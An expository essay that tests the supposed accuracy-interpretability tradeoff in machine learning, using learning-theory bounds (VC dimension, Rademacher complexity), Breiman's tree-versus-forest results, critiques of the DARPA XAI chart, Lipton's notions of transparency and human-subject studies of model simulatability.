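# Model complexity and interpretability: stating the supposed tradeoff precisely and testing it with learning theory

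## What the claim says, and the concepts needed to test it

In machine learning, a model is a rule that a computer has fitted to data and that turns an input, such as a loan applicant's records, into an output, such as a prediction of default. Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which a person can understand how the model gets from input to output. Some models are short enough to read in full, such as a checklist of five rules or a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions whose end points (its leaves) give the predictions. A large neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numerical parameters, too many for anyone to read that way. Many people in the field argue that the best predictors are complex and that complex models are hard to understand, so choosing a model people can understand means giving up some accuracy.

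*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the usual version. People can follow rule sets, decision trees and linear models because these are simple, and the same simplicity often leaves them with modest accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. Deep neural networks reach impressive accuracy, but the people who have to deal with their decisions cannot readily understand them. On this account accuracy and explainability generally run in opposite directions. Others deny it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, found firm assertions on both sides of the question and no agreed definition of interpretability under either. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the tradeoff as contentious, and reports the sceptics' view that it seldom shows up in practice, largely because nobody has an objective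 measure of interpretability. (A missing measure is a reason for not knowing whether there is a tradeoff, so it ought to trouble the sceptics as much as the believers.)

### Three claims under one name

Part of the trouble is that "the tradeoff" runs together three different claims:

- Claim A: more complex models are harder to understand.
- Claim B: more accurate models must be more complex.
- Claim C: therefore accuracy costs interpretability.

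Claim A is about how well people understand models, and a psychologist could test it without measuring the models' accuracy. Claim B is about a prediction task and the models available for it, not people. The strict form of B is that, for a given task and level of error, every model with that error or less has at least a certain complexity. If A also holds, so that people understand models above that complexity less well than models below it, then C follows.

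If B is false, some simple model is as accurate as the complex ones, so anyone who wants to understand the model can use the simple one without losing accuracy. If A is false, people can understand the accurate model however complex it is. In either case, C might still be true for some unrelated reason, but complexity would no longer be grounds for believing it.

People often hold A and B as tendencies, in which case C does not follow even when both are true. Suppose that across a collection of models, complexity has a correlation of 0.6 with difficulty of understanding and 0.6 with accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and difficulty can then lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so the more accurate models may even tend slightly to be easier to understand.

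In some cases, A and B both hold. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared models within the same family. Among linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of the input features, adding terms built from the original features let the model capture curved relationships and raised its accuracy, but greatly increased the number of terms. For example, a linear model on 10 features has 10 terms, the full quadratic version has 65, and the full cubic version has 285, which is more than most people could keep in their heads.

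*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues against claim A. Nobody memorises the weights of a large language model, so a person's mental picture of a complex algorithm cannot match its inner workings, but it can still predict the algorithm's behaviour well. People predict how objects fall without using general relativity. They can also predict how a very complicated network will sort photographs of dogs and cats, because they know what the animals look like, or how an intricate feed algorithm will behave if it puts posts about food at the top. This is a good argument against A if "understand" means "predict what it will do", but it is much less useful to an engineer who wants to know why the network mistook a particular dog for a cat. Anyone who asserts or denies A therefore has to specify whether "complex" refers to the implementation or the behaviour, and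 what counts as understanding. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study of real policy settings in which supposedly interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability. This result also counts against A, but how much depends on how the study measured explainability.

Credit scoring provides evidence against B. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts an exchange between the statistician Leo Breiman, who had described an "Occam dilemma" between accuracy and simplicity, and Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac. Hoadley replied that he did not see the dilemma in his own work. He used medium-sized trees with a generalised additive model (a sum of separate curves, one for each feature) in each leaf. He tried many ways of making the models more complex, but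 performance did not improve. The paper also cites experiments on newer credit data with a similar outcome. Hoadley's account is one practitioner's experience with one kind of data. B is a claim about a particular task, so it can fail for credit scoring and still hold for recognising objects in photographs.

### Models to read and models to explain

Another way to resist C is to keep the complex model and attach an explanation to it. The field distinguishes inherently interpretable models, which people read directly, from post-hoc explanations, produced after training for models that people cannot read. Short rule lists and small decision trees are inherently interpretable. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) notes that much of the appeal of post-hoc explanation is that it works with any model, so nobody has to sacrifice accuracy.

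A post-hoc explanation may be global or local. A global explanation covers the whole model. For example, an analyst might train a small decision tree to copy a neural network's outputs and then read the tree. A local explanation covers a single prediction. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) describes LIME, a widely used local method, in three steps. LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the complex model on each, and fits a simple model, typically linear, to the results. The simple model's weights show which features mattered near that input. Other local explanations include SHAP values, which divide the prediction among the input features using a formula from game theory; anchors, which are simple rules that pick out regions where the model mostly gives the same answer; and counterfactuals, which are nearby inputs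 for which the model gives a different answer.

LIME's linear model and the analyst's copied tree both stand in for the real model and can misrepresent it. The usual check is fidelity, which is how closely the explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. *Improving Explanations* also warns that some post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful to the process they describe, although they leave the model's accuracy unchanged.

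### Training error and error on new data

To say that a restriction "costs accuracy", one needs to say accuracy on what. The textbook example comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*. A newcomer to an island has never eaten a papaya. She tastes a few, writes down the colour, softness and tastiness of each, and wants a rule for the papayas she has yet to buy. Write $x$ for an input (colour and softness), $y$ for its label (tasty or not), $h$ for a candidate rule and $m$ for the number of examples. The training error of $h$ is the share of the examples that it gets wrong:

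$$\hat R_S(h) = \frac{\#\{i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\}}{m}.$$

Its error on new data, which theorists call the risk, is the probability that it mislabels a fresh papaya from the same source:

$$R(h) = \Pr[h(x) \neq y].$$

The newcomer can calculate $\hat R_S(h)$, but she can only estimate $R(h)$, using papayas that she kept out of the fitting. That estimate is the test error. The generalisation gap is the difference between $R(h)$ and $\hat R_S(h)$.

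A natural way to learn is to pick the rule with the lowest training error, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Without some restriction, it can fail completely. For example, a rule could repeat the recorded taste for any papaya identical to one in the notebook and answer "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is zero, the lowest possible. But if half of the island's papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, the rule is wrong about half of all new ones, a failure called overfitting.

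The standard remedy is to restrict the learner to a set of functions $H$, chosen before looking at the data and called a function class or hypothesis class. For papayas, $H$ might be all rectangles in the plane of colour and softness. Learning theory studies how the richness of this set, called its capacity, affects the gap. Two measures of capacity matter most here.

### VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, applies to classes of functions that output 1 or 0. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 1s and 0s, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class need not shatter every set of that size.

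A threshold on a line is a function that outputs 1 to the left of some cut-off $a$ and 0 to the right. Thresholds can shatter a single point, because moving the cut-off from one side of the point to the other changes its label. They can't shatter two points, because no threshold gives 0 to the left one and 1 to the right one, so their VC dimension is 1.

An interval classifier labels a point 1 if it lies between two end points and 0 otherwise. Given two points, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither, so all four labellings are possible. With three points, the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible because an interval that covers the outer points also covers the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2.

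Half-planes assign 1 to points on one side of a straight line in the plane and 0 to points on the other. They can produce all eight labellings of the three corners of a triangle. In two of these the labels all agree, and the line can miss the triangle. In the other six one corner differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them. Half-planes cannot produce all sixteen labellings of four points, wherever the points lie, as the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* shows in two cases. If the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line puts one diagonal pair on one side and the other pair on the other. If one point lies within the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all of them. Half-planes therefore have VC dimension 3. More generally, linear classifiers on $n$ features have VC dimension $n+1$.

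Shattering matters because, when a class can produce every labelling of a set, the labels of some points don't narrow down the labels of the rest. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." If the class shatters $2m$ points and the learner sees the labels of $m$ of them, every labelling of the other $m$ is still possible.

### Rademacher complexity

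The VC dimension gives one whole number and ignores where the data lie. Rademacher complexity is finer. Give each of the $m$ sample points a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus one with equal chance, and find the function in the class that agrees best with those signs. Then average the best score over all the random signs. With functions that output $+1$ or $-1$, the formula is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(H) = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{h \in H}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_m h(x_m)\big)\Big],$$

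where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the random signs. This is the empirical version, for one sample; the average over samples of size $m$ is $\mathfrak R_m(H)$. Since the signs are pure noise, the number measures how well the class can fit noise.

We can work out the case of thresholds on two points by hand. Of the four equally likely sign patterns, a threshold can match $(+,+)$, $(+,-)$ and $(-,-)$ perfectly, scoring 1 on each. On $(-,+)$ it can get at most one point right, so its best score is 0. The average is $3/4$. The same counting gives the other entries below.

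| Class | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Intervals | 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| All functions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A value of 1 means that the class shatters the points, so the VC dimension is the last column with a 1. Fractions below 1 measure how much freedom the class has left. A single fixed function scores zero, however complicated it is, because random signs agree with it half the time on average.

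### Why richer classes need more data

Suppose the newcomer judging papayas chooses from a finite class of rules that contains a perfect one. She could still choose a bad rule that happens to get all her examples right. A rule with true error above 5% fits all $m$ examples with probability at most $0.95^m$, which shrinks fast as $m$ grows. But the class may contain many bad rules, and the probability that at least one of them fits every example can be as large as the sum of their individual probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this to show that $\log(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples suffice for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|H|$ is the number of rules in the class. For 5% error and 95% confidence, about 200 examples suffice for a class of a thousand rules, and about 340 for a class of a million.

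This way of counting also works for infinite classes, such as thresholds, if we treat functions that give the same answers on the sample as one. There are over a million ways to label 20 points, but thresholds produce only 21 of them. In general, the maximum number of labellings a class can produce doubles with each added point up to the VC dimension, and beyond that grows only polynomially. A class with a low VC dimension therefore has few distinct chances to fit the sample by luck.

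The result is a uniform-convergence bound, so called because it covers every function in the class at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample,

$$\max_{h \in H} \left|R(h) - \hat R_S(h)\right| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. For a fixed confidence level, then, the worst gap is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VCdim}(H)/m}$. Halving the bound takes four times the data, and a class with a hundred times the VC dimension needs roughly a hundred times the data for the same guarantee. Rademacher complexity yields a bound of the same kind: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

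$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \mathfrak R_m(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Empirical risk minimisation needs a guarantee for the whole class, because nobody knows in advance which function it will pick. Let $g$ be the largest gap between training error and error on new data for any function in the class, $\hat h$ the chosen function, and $h^*$ the function in the class with the lowest error on new data. The error of $\hat h$ on new data is at most its training error plus $g$. Its training error is no higher than that of $h^*$, which is at most $R(h^*) + g$. Hence $R(\hat h) \le R(h^*) + 2g$. A richer class can lower the approximation error, $R(h^*)$, but it raises the bound of $2g$ on the estimation error, $R(\hat h) - R(h^*)$.

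These are worst-case guarantees, and they are very loose for neural networks. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, notes that the VC dimension of an ordinary network is finite but so large that the bound requires far more data than the network needs to perform well in practice. The bound also gets worse as parameters are added, whereas real performance typically improves. The theorem still holds for neural networks, but it covers every function the network could express, including contrived ones that no real task would require.

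### Why a link with interpretability is natural to suspect

A statistician caps the depth of a decision tree so that it will generalise, and a hospital caps it so that a doctor can follow it. The cap may well be the same number. Nagarajan and Li expect a formal connection because a more complicated decision boundary is generally harder for a person to understand, and learning theory already ties the complexity of a model class to its performance on new data. If the two kinds of complexity were the same, requiring interpretability could even improve accuracy wherever data are scarce.

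Capacity and difficulty of reading are not obviously the same thing. Capacity belongs to a class, while a person reads a single model, which has no meaningful VC dimension of its own. Consider a class that contains only two enormous neural networks, with all their weights fixed in advance. Its VC dimension is at most 1, but nobody can read either network. By contrast, the class of functions that answer 1 where $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, with a single adjustable number $\theta$, has infinite VC dimension, even though each function fits on one line. Readability also depends on how a model is written, so Dziugaite and colleagues treat $H$ as a set of written representations. A person may be able to read one representation of a classifier but not another, although both give the same answers and so have the same error.

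None of this rules out a link, but it means someone has to show one. Günther and colleagues, for instance, apply Rademacher complexity to the set of models that an observer still considers possible after seeing an explanation, rather than using it to bound a learner's error.

Testing the tradeoff first requires a definition of interpretability, because claims A and C have no content without one. It also requires a measure of complexity suited to what is being measured, either a class of functions or a single model. We can then calculate the loss of accuracy, first from the bounds above and then on real data. We turn to the models and explanations themselves last, because the earlier steps are needed to establish what a simple tree, a local explanation or a circuit (a part of a neural network that suffices for some behaviour) would have to achieve to count as understood.

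## Why the tradeoff is widely assumed

Three sources have done much to spread belief in the tradeoff: a 2001 essay by Leo Breiman, a figure in a popular statistics textbook, and a chart from a US Department of Defense research programme. Only Breiman reported measurements, and he measured accuracy, not interpretability.

### Breiman's trees and forests

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) mainly wanted to persuade other statisticians to judge models by how well they predict, and he discussed the tradeoff as a secondary point. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest grows many trees, say 100, with some randomness in each so that they differ, and the trees vote on the answer. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because it is so hard to trace how 100 trees arrived at a vote. He concluded that accuracy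 generally requires more complex methods, which he called the "Occam dilemma".

He supported the prediction grades by comparing forests with single trees on ten data sets. The single trees came from CART, a tree-growing program that he and three colleagues had published in 1984. For the five smaller sets, he held out a random tenth of the cases, trained on the rest, and averaged the test error over 100 repetitions. The five larger sets came with their own test data.

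| Data set | Single tree, test error (%) | Random forest, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest had the lower error on all ten data sets, and on five of them it cut the error by more than half. The gain varied widely. On the diabetes data the forest barely helped, and on the shuttle data it cut the mistakes in 14,500 cases from nine to one.

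These figures support claim B (more accurate models must be more complex) as a tendency, but not in its strict form, which would require every small tree to do worse than the forest. CART uses rules of thumb to split and prune, and does not search for the best tree of a given size. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that Breiman treated CART's performance as that of decision trees in general, when a better tree might exist that CART could not find. Modern computers can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, but Breiman's table doesn't show whether one of those would have closed a gap as large as the one on the digits. In a comment printed with Breiman's essay, the statistician Brad Efron wrote that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning the old standard.

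Breiman's only evidence for the interpretability grades was an anecdote. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal trials and showed a large decision tree to an audience of Colorado judges. One of its splits separated out District N, where cases took longer. On his way out, he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet. That judge had taken a single fact from a single split, and he already believed it. Nobody asked the judges to make predictions from the tree or tested them on anything else. The A+ and the F are reasonable guesses by an experienced statistician, but they are weak evidence for claim A (more complex models are harder to understand).

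The essay contains a small counterexample to its own dilemma. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the variables, converted into a probability) using all 19 variables had an error of 17.4%, and a random forest had 12.3%. Breiman used the forest to pick out two variables that were close substitutes for each other. A logistic regression on just one of them had an error of 15.7%, lower than that of the 19-variable model. The difference is only about three patients, and Breiman had used the same patients to pick out the variable, so the result is weak evidence.

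Breiman thought it was wrong to frame the question as a choice between accuracy and interpretability. He wrote that the goal is accurate information about how the inputs relate to the outcome, so an analyst should first build the most accurate model and then find ways to extract information from it. But he still believed that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict in practice. Hoadley, the credit-scoring practitioner, told him that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that Hoadley's method was an exception, while Rudin thinks it is the norm. Breiman's ten comparisons can't settle the disagreement because none includes a carefully built scorecard.

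### Two charts without data

The textbook figure appears in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (2013), by Gareth James, Daniela Witten, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. It plots methods with flexibility on the horizontal axis and interpretability on the vertical axis. The lasso, a form of linear regression that can drop variables, is at the top left. Trees are in the middle, and support vector machines, which can draw very intricate boundaries between classes, are near the bottom right. Neither axis has units, and the positions are the authors' judgement. The figure also does not show accuracy. Flexibility is close to what learning theorists call capacity, and the book warns that a less flexible method often predicts better because flexible ones can overfit. The figure therefore illustrates claim A at most, and anyone who reads it as a chart of accuracy against interpretability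 is adding claim B.

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) issued a call for research proposals titled *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, the same title as the survey mentioned earlier. It asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and cited no study or data. In 2019 Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" such a tension, and printed the defence chart, which plots performance against explainability. Deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability, decision trees are at the opposite extreme, and families such as random forests lie between them. Gunning and Aha call the chart a "notional graph", meaning an illustration, not a plot of results. DARPA was also paying for research to make models more explainable while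 keeping their performance high, which would make little sense if the tradeoff were unavoidable.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that the chart of accuracy against interpretability was not generated from data and had no quantities on its axes. She doubted that anyone could name the algorithms it appears to compare on a single data set. She also questioned whether it would be fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. An analyst can always produce a smooth tradeoff by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy falls, but this is not how people work on real problems.

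She also objected to the idea of a fixed data set. She had worked on predicting electrical grid failures across New York City from messy records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when her team read the models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and started again, so on her account interpretability improves accuracy.

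The objection shows that the invented chart is not evidence, but the claim it illustrates could still be true. After a readable model reveals errors in the data, as in the New York case, a team can correct them and train a complex model on the corrected data. The case is therefore a good reason to use readable models while working on a problem, but a weaker reason to require that the final model be readable.

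### The case without the charts

A decent argument for the tradeoff starts from the limits of human memory and doesn't depend on either chart. Rudin, who rejects the tradeoff, cites the usual estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, as a reason to prefer models with few variables. If understanding a model means holding all of it in mind, then large models are harder to understand than small ones, and claim A follows.

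But a memory limit only separates models that fit within it from models that don't. A linear model with 285 terms and a network with a billion weights both far exceed it, so the limit cannot justify ranking forests, support vector machines and neural networks against one another, as the DARPA chart does. Readers can also take a model in pieces. A tree with five successive yes/no splits can have 32 leaves, but anyone following a single prediction needs only five answers and can ignore the other 31 leaves. Similarly, a reader can study a generalised additive model one curve at a time. This helps less with a forest, because each prediction depends on all of its trees. The memory limit therefore supports A for a reader who needs the whole model at once, but much less for one who needs to check a single decision. Only experiments on readers can show how closely people's actual difficulty follows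 model size.

Anyone free to choose from all models can also choose any interpretable one, so requiring interpretability can never improve on the best model available. This undisputed point supports claim C (gaining accuracy means losing interpretability) without relying on A or B. However, the requirement may not reduce accuracy at all. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, considers the set of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. Requiring interpretability increases error by more than that margin only if no model in the set is interpretable, and he warns against assuming this in advance. The point also concerns the best model that exists, not the one a learner finds with limited data, and restricting the learner to a smaller class can help it find a more accurate model.

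The success of large networks on images and language makes the argument persuasive. Breiman's digits came from handwritten ZIP codes, each a 16-by-16 grid of grey pixels. A single tree misclassified 17.1% of them, a forest 6.2%, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%. On a larger collection of digits, a forest of more than 1,000 shallow trees reduced the error to 0.7%, which Breiman considered close to the limit of human performance. The systems that now recognise objects in photographs or write fluent text are much larger, and nobody has produced a checklist or a small tree that performs comparably. After decades of work, the failure to find such a model is strong evidence for B on these tasks, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

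Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and she denies the tradeoff mainly for structured data with meaningful features. A criminal-justice record, for example, lists a person's age and past arrests. Someone has already described much of the person before the learning starts, and a short rule can refer to either feature. A photograph supplies only pixels, and a single pixel gives little evidence of whether the picture contains a chair, so the network has to build its own description of the chair.

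Her reply to Breiman offers another explanation, based on noise. A photograph of a chair is always labeled "chair", but two people with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict their behavior perfectly. She argues that such noise leaves many models about equally good, and that some of them are likely to be simple. She counts both vision and language as non-noisy. This is doubtful for language, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Models that predict the next word have still improved a great deal with size, so the contrast between raw inputs and meaningful features may explain more than noise does. Breiman's table only partly fits the noise explanation. Both methods make many errors on the diabetes and glass data, but the forest hardly helps on the diabetes data and is better by more than eight points on the glass data.

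A and B together support C for photographs if understanding a model means reading all of it. Rudin replies that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. If the result is still a large network, this reply changes what counts as understanding but doesn't contradict B. B needs separate evidence for loan records or hospital charts. Comparisons on tabular data can provide it, but only if researchers make a serious attempt at the simple model. Rudin suspects that many have stopped trying because they believe in the tradeoff. If so, that belief partly explains why the literature lacks accurate simple models.

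### Whether a cost in accuracy is a conflict of values

Even if C holds for some task, so that the best readable model makes more errors than the best unreadable one, a hospital does not necessarily have to choose between correct diagnoses and doctors who understand the system. Fazelpour rejects the inference from the first tradeoff to the second, calling it the direct-correspondence view. The formal tradeoff is between two properties of a model, whereas a hospital cares about the resulting decisions, which depend on much besides the model.

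In medicine and many other settings, the model advises a person who makes the decision, so a less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions if its mistakes are easier to spot. In an invented example, an opaque model is right about 92 patients in 100, and a doctor who cannot tell when it is wrong always follows it. A readable model is right about only 90, but the doctor can see how it reached its answers. If the doctor corrects four of its ten mistakes and wrongly overrules it once, 93 of the decisions are right.

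Updating a model can have a similar effect, because a new version may be more accurate overall but fail on cases where users had good reason to rely on the old one. Developers can require the new version to stay consistent with what users have learned to expect. This may lower its accuracy on a test set but improve the results people get with it.

None of this refutes C, and the gains are not automatic. Fazelpour notes that some local explanations have led experts to rely more on a system's output and check it less, which made their decisions worse. He also accepts that values can still conflict. For instance, consulting more of the people affected may improve a decision but delay it.

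Fazelpour also argues that measures of accuracy and interpretability can be poor proxies for what people want from a model. A health service may want to find the patients in greatest need but train its model on past spending, because spending is easier to record. Spending was a particularly poor guide to need for Black patients, so a model that predicts spending more accurately may be no better at finding the people who need care. Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. Fazelpour cites a case in which people lost trust in a prediction when they saw that it came from a simple decision tree, although the simplicity was meant to win their trust. If trust was the reason for wanting an interpretable model, giving up accuracy for that tree would have been a mistake.

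## Choosing a definition of interpretability

A regulator who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs something different from an engineer who is looking for a fault, although both would say that they want a model they can understand. As Fazelpour notes, people seldom want interpretability for its own sake. They want trust, safety or accountability, and they disagree about which formal property of a model would provide it. A vague definition does little harm in conversation, but nobody can prove a theorem with one. Anyone who wants a definition precise enough for a proof has to settle five points:

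- who the reader is: a layperson, a cardiologist, perhaps another computer program
- what the reader must be able to do, such as predict the model's output or find a change to the input that would alter it
- how much time the reader has, or how long the model may be
- how many mistakes the reader may make, and how large
- whether the definition applies to a function, meaning the pairing of inputs with outputs, or to one written form of that function.

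In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give reasons for including the reader and the time available in the definition. A nurse has to understand a warning quickly, while a scientist may spend days on a model. A clinician who already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental disorders can treat them as one item, where a layperson has to remember two.

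Here is a definition that settles all five. Call a written model $w$ interpretable if a reader drawn at random from a stated population, given $w$ and a random input $x$, can work out the output to within $\varepsilon$ in $t$ seconds, at least 95% of the time:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{reader's answer} - w(x)| \le \varepsilon \text{ within } t \text{ seconds}\,\big] \ge 0.95.$$

Experiments can test this definition, but it is hard to use in a proof because no formula describes what a reader will do. To prove a theorem, researchers have to replace the reader with a quantity calculated from the model, then show by experiment that the quantity tracks what real readers do.

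### Size in a fixed language

The usual replacement is size, measured as the number of leaves in a tree, rules in a list or non-zero weights in a linear model. Size is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on the language used to write the model.

One function of 20 bits returns "yes" if the number of ones is odd and "no" otherwise. That sentence describes it completely, but a decision tree that checks one bit at each split needs $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves to compute it. If a path reached a leaf without checking one of the bits, flipping that bit would change the right answer but not the leaf, so the tree would get one of the two inputs wrong. Every path therefore has to check all 20 bits, which means each of the $2^{20}$ inputs needs its own leaf.

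Other languages can express this function, called parity, with much smaller models. If branches may rejoin, the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so 39 questions are enough, one about the first bit and two about each of the other 19. If a single split may test the parity of a group of bits, the tree needs only two leaves. A proof that every accurate single-bit tree is enormous therefore supports claim B (more accurate models must be more complex) only for people who have to use single-bit trees.

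Fixing the language doesn't remove the difficulty, because two short programs in the same language can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to read. Both of these Python programs compute parity:

```
def odd(bits):
    return sum(bits) % 2 == 1

def f(q):
    z = 3
    for k in q:
        z = z + k * (10 - 2 * z)
    return z * z > 20
```

The first adds up the bits and checks whether the total is odd. In the second, `z` starts at 3. Each 1 in the input switches it between 3 and 7, and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so it ends at 7 exactly when the number of ones is odd. The last line checks for this in a roundabout way, since 49 is more than 20 and 9 is not.

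The second program is longer, but at five lines it is still short. A reader could run it by hand on any input without noticing that it computes parity, though a reader who already knows this can confirm it in a minute. Any definition of interpretability that applies to functions must treat the two programs the same, because both compute parity. Dziugaite and colleagues avoid this problem by working with written forms, and they take the set judged interpretable as given.

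### Lipton's three notions

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For example, we can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single solution, but we have no such guarantee for deep learning.

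Lipton distinguishes two versions of simulatability, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction. The parity tree has over a million leaves, which is too many to simulate as a whole, but any one prediction takes only 20 questions. The obfuscated program is simulatable in both senses, although a reader who simulates it perfectly may have no idea what it is for. So simulatability is weaker than what most people mean by understanding. Decomposability is closer to that meaning in this case, because the program doesn't satisfy it. Nobody could give an intuitive meaning to the 3 or to `10 - 2 * z`.

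Readers can also misinterpret a decomposable model. A linear model's weights depend on which other features it includes, even though each weight seems to show how strongly its feature is associated with the outcome. In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who takes that weight at face value can form a false belief about vaccines.

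Lipton argues that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models also often need heavily engineered features to compete with networks that work on nearly raw inputs. A linear model with such features keeps its algorithmic transparency but loses decomposability. Lipton's argument is a further problem for the DARPA chart, which ranks whole families.

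Lipton does not define "reasonable" time, but suggests that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That is a wide range for a theorem, since three orders of magnitude separate ten seconds from nearly three hours. Researchers have therefore had to set their own limits or tests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* adopts Lipton's three notions and makes ordinary decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for measuring either simulatability or decomposability, and used a survey. It tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. It measured both by the share of correct answers, which at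 least makes the task explicit.

### Whether size predicts what readers can do

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. This leaves "understandable" undefined, and the more useful part of their paper is about testing. They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real experts on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses.
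- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task. They might predict the model's output (forward simulation) or say what would have to change for the output to be different (counterfactual simulation).
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, only a proxy such as sparsity.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think a proxy for interpretability is most appropriate once experiments on people have validated it, but they also allow one when a method is still immature or when such experiments would be unethical. Neither exception applies to model size, which people have used as a proxy for decades, so experiments on people should support its use.

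*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated Manhattan apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two features or eight, presented either with its weights visible or as a black box. The two-feature model priced an apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Both models gave the same rounded prices on the ordinary test apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour there came from how the model was presented.

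In the first experiment, about 1,000 people saw a model and tried to guess its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed best. Based on the published test statistics, their advantage over the other three groups was about 0.9 standard deviations of the participants' average error, and about 1.0 in a repeat with 750 new people. Both are large effects. But the people who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than those who saw no weights. The number of features accounted for about a tenth of the variation in guessing error, and showing the weights accounted on its own for about a hundredth.

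This is good evidence for claim A (more complex models are harder to understand) in the case of laypeople simulating a linear model. It compares only two model sizes, so it can't show how difficulty grows between or beyond them.

Being able to simulate the model didn't help people use it. Participants followed the readable two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although following it would have improved their estimates. The experimenters also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the two-feature formula gives $1,516,000. People who could see the weights corrected this inflated price by about 0.2 standard deviations less than people who could not in the first experiment, and 0.3 less in the second. The gap disappeared in the third, where participants made their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in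 the fourth, but not when a message pointed out the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. Whatever the cause, a definition based on simulation is a poor guide to whether people will catch a model's mistakes.

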